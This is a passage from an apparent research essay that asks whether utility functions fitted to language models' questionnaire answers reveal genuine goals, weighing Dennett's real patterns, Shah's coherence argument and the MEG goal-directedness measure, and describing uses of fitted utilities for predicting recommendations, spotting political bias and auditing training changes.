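The account most favorable to Mazeika and colleagues comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argues that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list. His example is a picture of 900 black and white dots that form five black bars with some random errors. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and then listing the errors takes fewer, provided there aren't too many errors.

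By this standard, the ranking that predicts GPT-4o's choices is real, because describing the ranking and listing its exceptions takes only about 43% as many bits as listing the winner of every pair, even if the ranking is wrong about 8% of the pairs. It would still be real if nothing inside the model corresponded to it. Dennett rejects the view, which he attributes to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, that beliefs are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain.

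Dennett also allows that the same data can contain two equally real patterns. In his example, one observer uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, while another uses a complicated pattern and makes fewer. Both profit from betting on what happens next. A single ranking and a mixture of rankings could be two such patterns in a model's choices, and there might be no fact about which is the model's true ordering. There may also be no fact about whether the preferences belong to the model or to its character, unless the two descriptions lead to different predictions.

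A ranking of cities by population is also a real pattern, so being real isn't enough to make a pattern a desire. Dennett thinks we attribute beliefs and desires to people because this lets us predict what they will do, such as ducking when someone throws a brick at them. A desire must therefore help predict action. In the writing competition, predicting that texts for higher-ranked outcomes would win was about as accurate as flipping a coin. On Dennett's account, if a model ranks pandas highly but never works for them, its answers contain a real pattern, but attributing a desire to save pandas to it adds nothing useful.

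A neat ranking may also make a model's preferences look more definite than they are. Dennett suggests that beliefs seem sharper than the processes behind them because people express them in separate words. A question that allows only "A" or "B" could similarly turn a vague leaning into a definite choice.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues that maximizing a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his argument from two premises, that any behavior maximizes some utility function and that not all behavior is goal-directed. One of Shah's examples of behavior that isn't goal-directed is a robot that only twitches.

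Fitting utilities to short descriptions of outcomes avoids part of this problem, because such a fit can fail. But a consistent ranking still doesn't show that the model pursues the outcomes it ranks high. Shah would therefore say that a model that ranks outcomes but never works for them may have no goals, and that its coherence is no evidence that it does. Showing that it has goals would require further facts, such as how it acts or how developers trained it.

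The *Comment* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behavior. Grace (2021) makes a related objection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Grace argues that coherence arguments still imply a force toward goal-directed behavior, which Grace describes as consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. If so, a model that only ranks outcomes might lack goals today but acquire them later.

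The growing coherence of larger models is probably not a sign of this pressure. A money pump works only on an agent that acts on its cyclic preferences, so a model loses nothing by giving cyclic answers to a questionnaire. Training on long tasks, where going in circles lowers the reward, seems a more likely source of the pressure, and its effects should appear at least as clearly in the model's actions as in its answers.

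### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. Their measure captures how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given utility than by guessing at random. For a single decision with $n$ options, it is

$$\text{MEG}_U = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ln P_\beta(d \mid s) - \ln\frac{1}{n}\right], \qquad P_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,\,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d',\,s]}}$$

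where MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, $s$ is the situation, $d$ is the decision the system makes, and $\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]$ is the utility that decision should lead to on average. The number $\beta$ says how reliably the imagined decision maker picks the better option, and the formula uses whichever value predicts the system best. The outer average is over the situations the system faces and the decisions it actually makes.

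In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. One that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behavior is just as predictable from the cheese. The researchers note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

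MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for goal-directedness with respect to a utility it can't affect. If a model answers on a preference questionnaire that it prefers a restored wetland to a stadium, nobody restores a wetland as a result. Its answers therefore score zero for goal-directedness toward wetlands, no matter how well a utility function fits them.

A researcher could try to avoid this by measuring goal-directedness toward the answers themselves, which the model does control. But then, if the utility function can be complicated enough, every system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore write that applying the measure to a language model's own text would not be very insightful.

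The score is useful only if the model controls something other than its own words. Suppose a model that ranks the wetland above the stadium must give a grant to one of them, and they are listed in random order. If it always funds the first project listed, the wetland gets the money half the time and the model scores 0. If the wetland gets the money 80% of the time, the model scores 0.19, as the mouse did. MacDermott and colleagues would therefore give a model that never works for what it ranks highly a score of zero on the tasks tested. They would not infer that it has no goals, since it may be pursuing something nobody thought to measure.

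The sponsor in the writing competition was fictional, so the measure, applied strictly, would give every model a score of zero. A researcher would have to calculate the score as if the prompt's story were true, which is reasonable only if the model believed it.

The measure also produces lower scores for goals that are easy to achieve. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world and calculated scores for the best possible route each time. The score for pursuing the intended goal fell as the target grew, because more routes would have reached it anyway. Similarly, advice to donors is weak evidence of a preference, because a model trying to answer accurately can make the same recommendation.

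MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score depends on the situations in which someone observes the system. Two almost identical systems can get very different scores if an early decision leads them into different situations. They suggest that true goals might continue to predict behavior when the situation changes, while spurious ones predict it only in the original setting, but leave this idea to future work. If they are right, accurate prediction in new situations is better evidence of goals than even high held-out accuracy in the original setting.

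These accounts give little reason to deny that a system has goals if an ordering guides its actions, as long as guiding means more than producing answers when asked. If fitted utilities predicted a model's payments, plans and effort in many unfamiliar situations, Dennett would need little else to attribute goals to the model, and MacDermott and colleagues' measure would give it a high score. Shah's objection would also be much weaker, because the evidence would be about what the model does. The weakest premises in the argument from fit to goals are therefore that the ordering is the model's own and that it guides the model's actions.

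### What a good fit does support

Fitted utilities can be useful even if the model has no goals. A ranking fitted to a model's answers can help predict which of two charities the model will recommend, whether the ranking reflects the model's values, its beliefs about the charities or a character it is playing. The prediction is most reliable when the new question resembles those used to fit the ranking.

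Fitted utilities can also reveal biases that are hard to see in single answers. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to 150 US policy proposals and placed the models on a map alongside the simulated politicians. Most of the models clustered together, in line with earlier reports that language models lean left. Such a bias could matter to a user who asks for policy advice, even if the model has no political aims. But a bias in abstract choices may not appear with the wording and tasks the model will face in use, so it needs to be tested there. For example, GPT-4o's ranking of lives by country turned into ties when the model could answer "no preference".

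A developer can also use utilities to check what training has changed. After Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate simulated citizen panels, the model's position on the political map shifted and its measured bias fell. Repeating the same questions after each update could reveal unintended changes, although a change in the answers might not carry over to behavior.

Finally, a fitted utility function can help researchers choose which goals to test for, as it did in Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition. Researchers can repeat that experiment as models change, using new rankings and tasks in which the model controls more than the quality of an essay.
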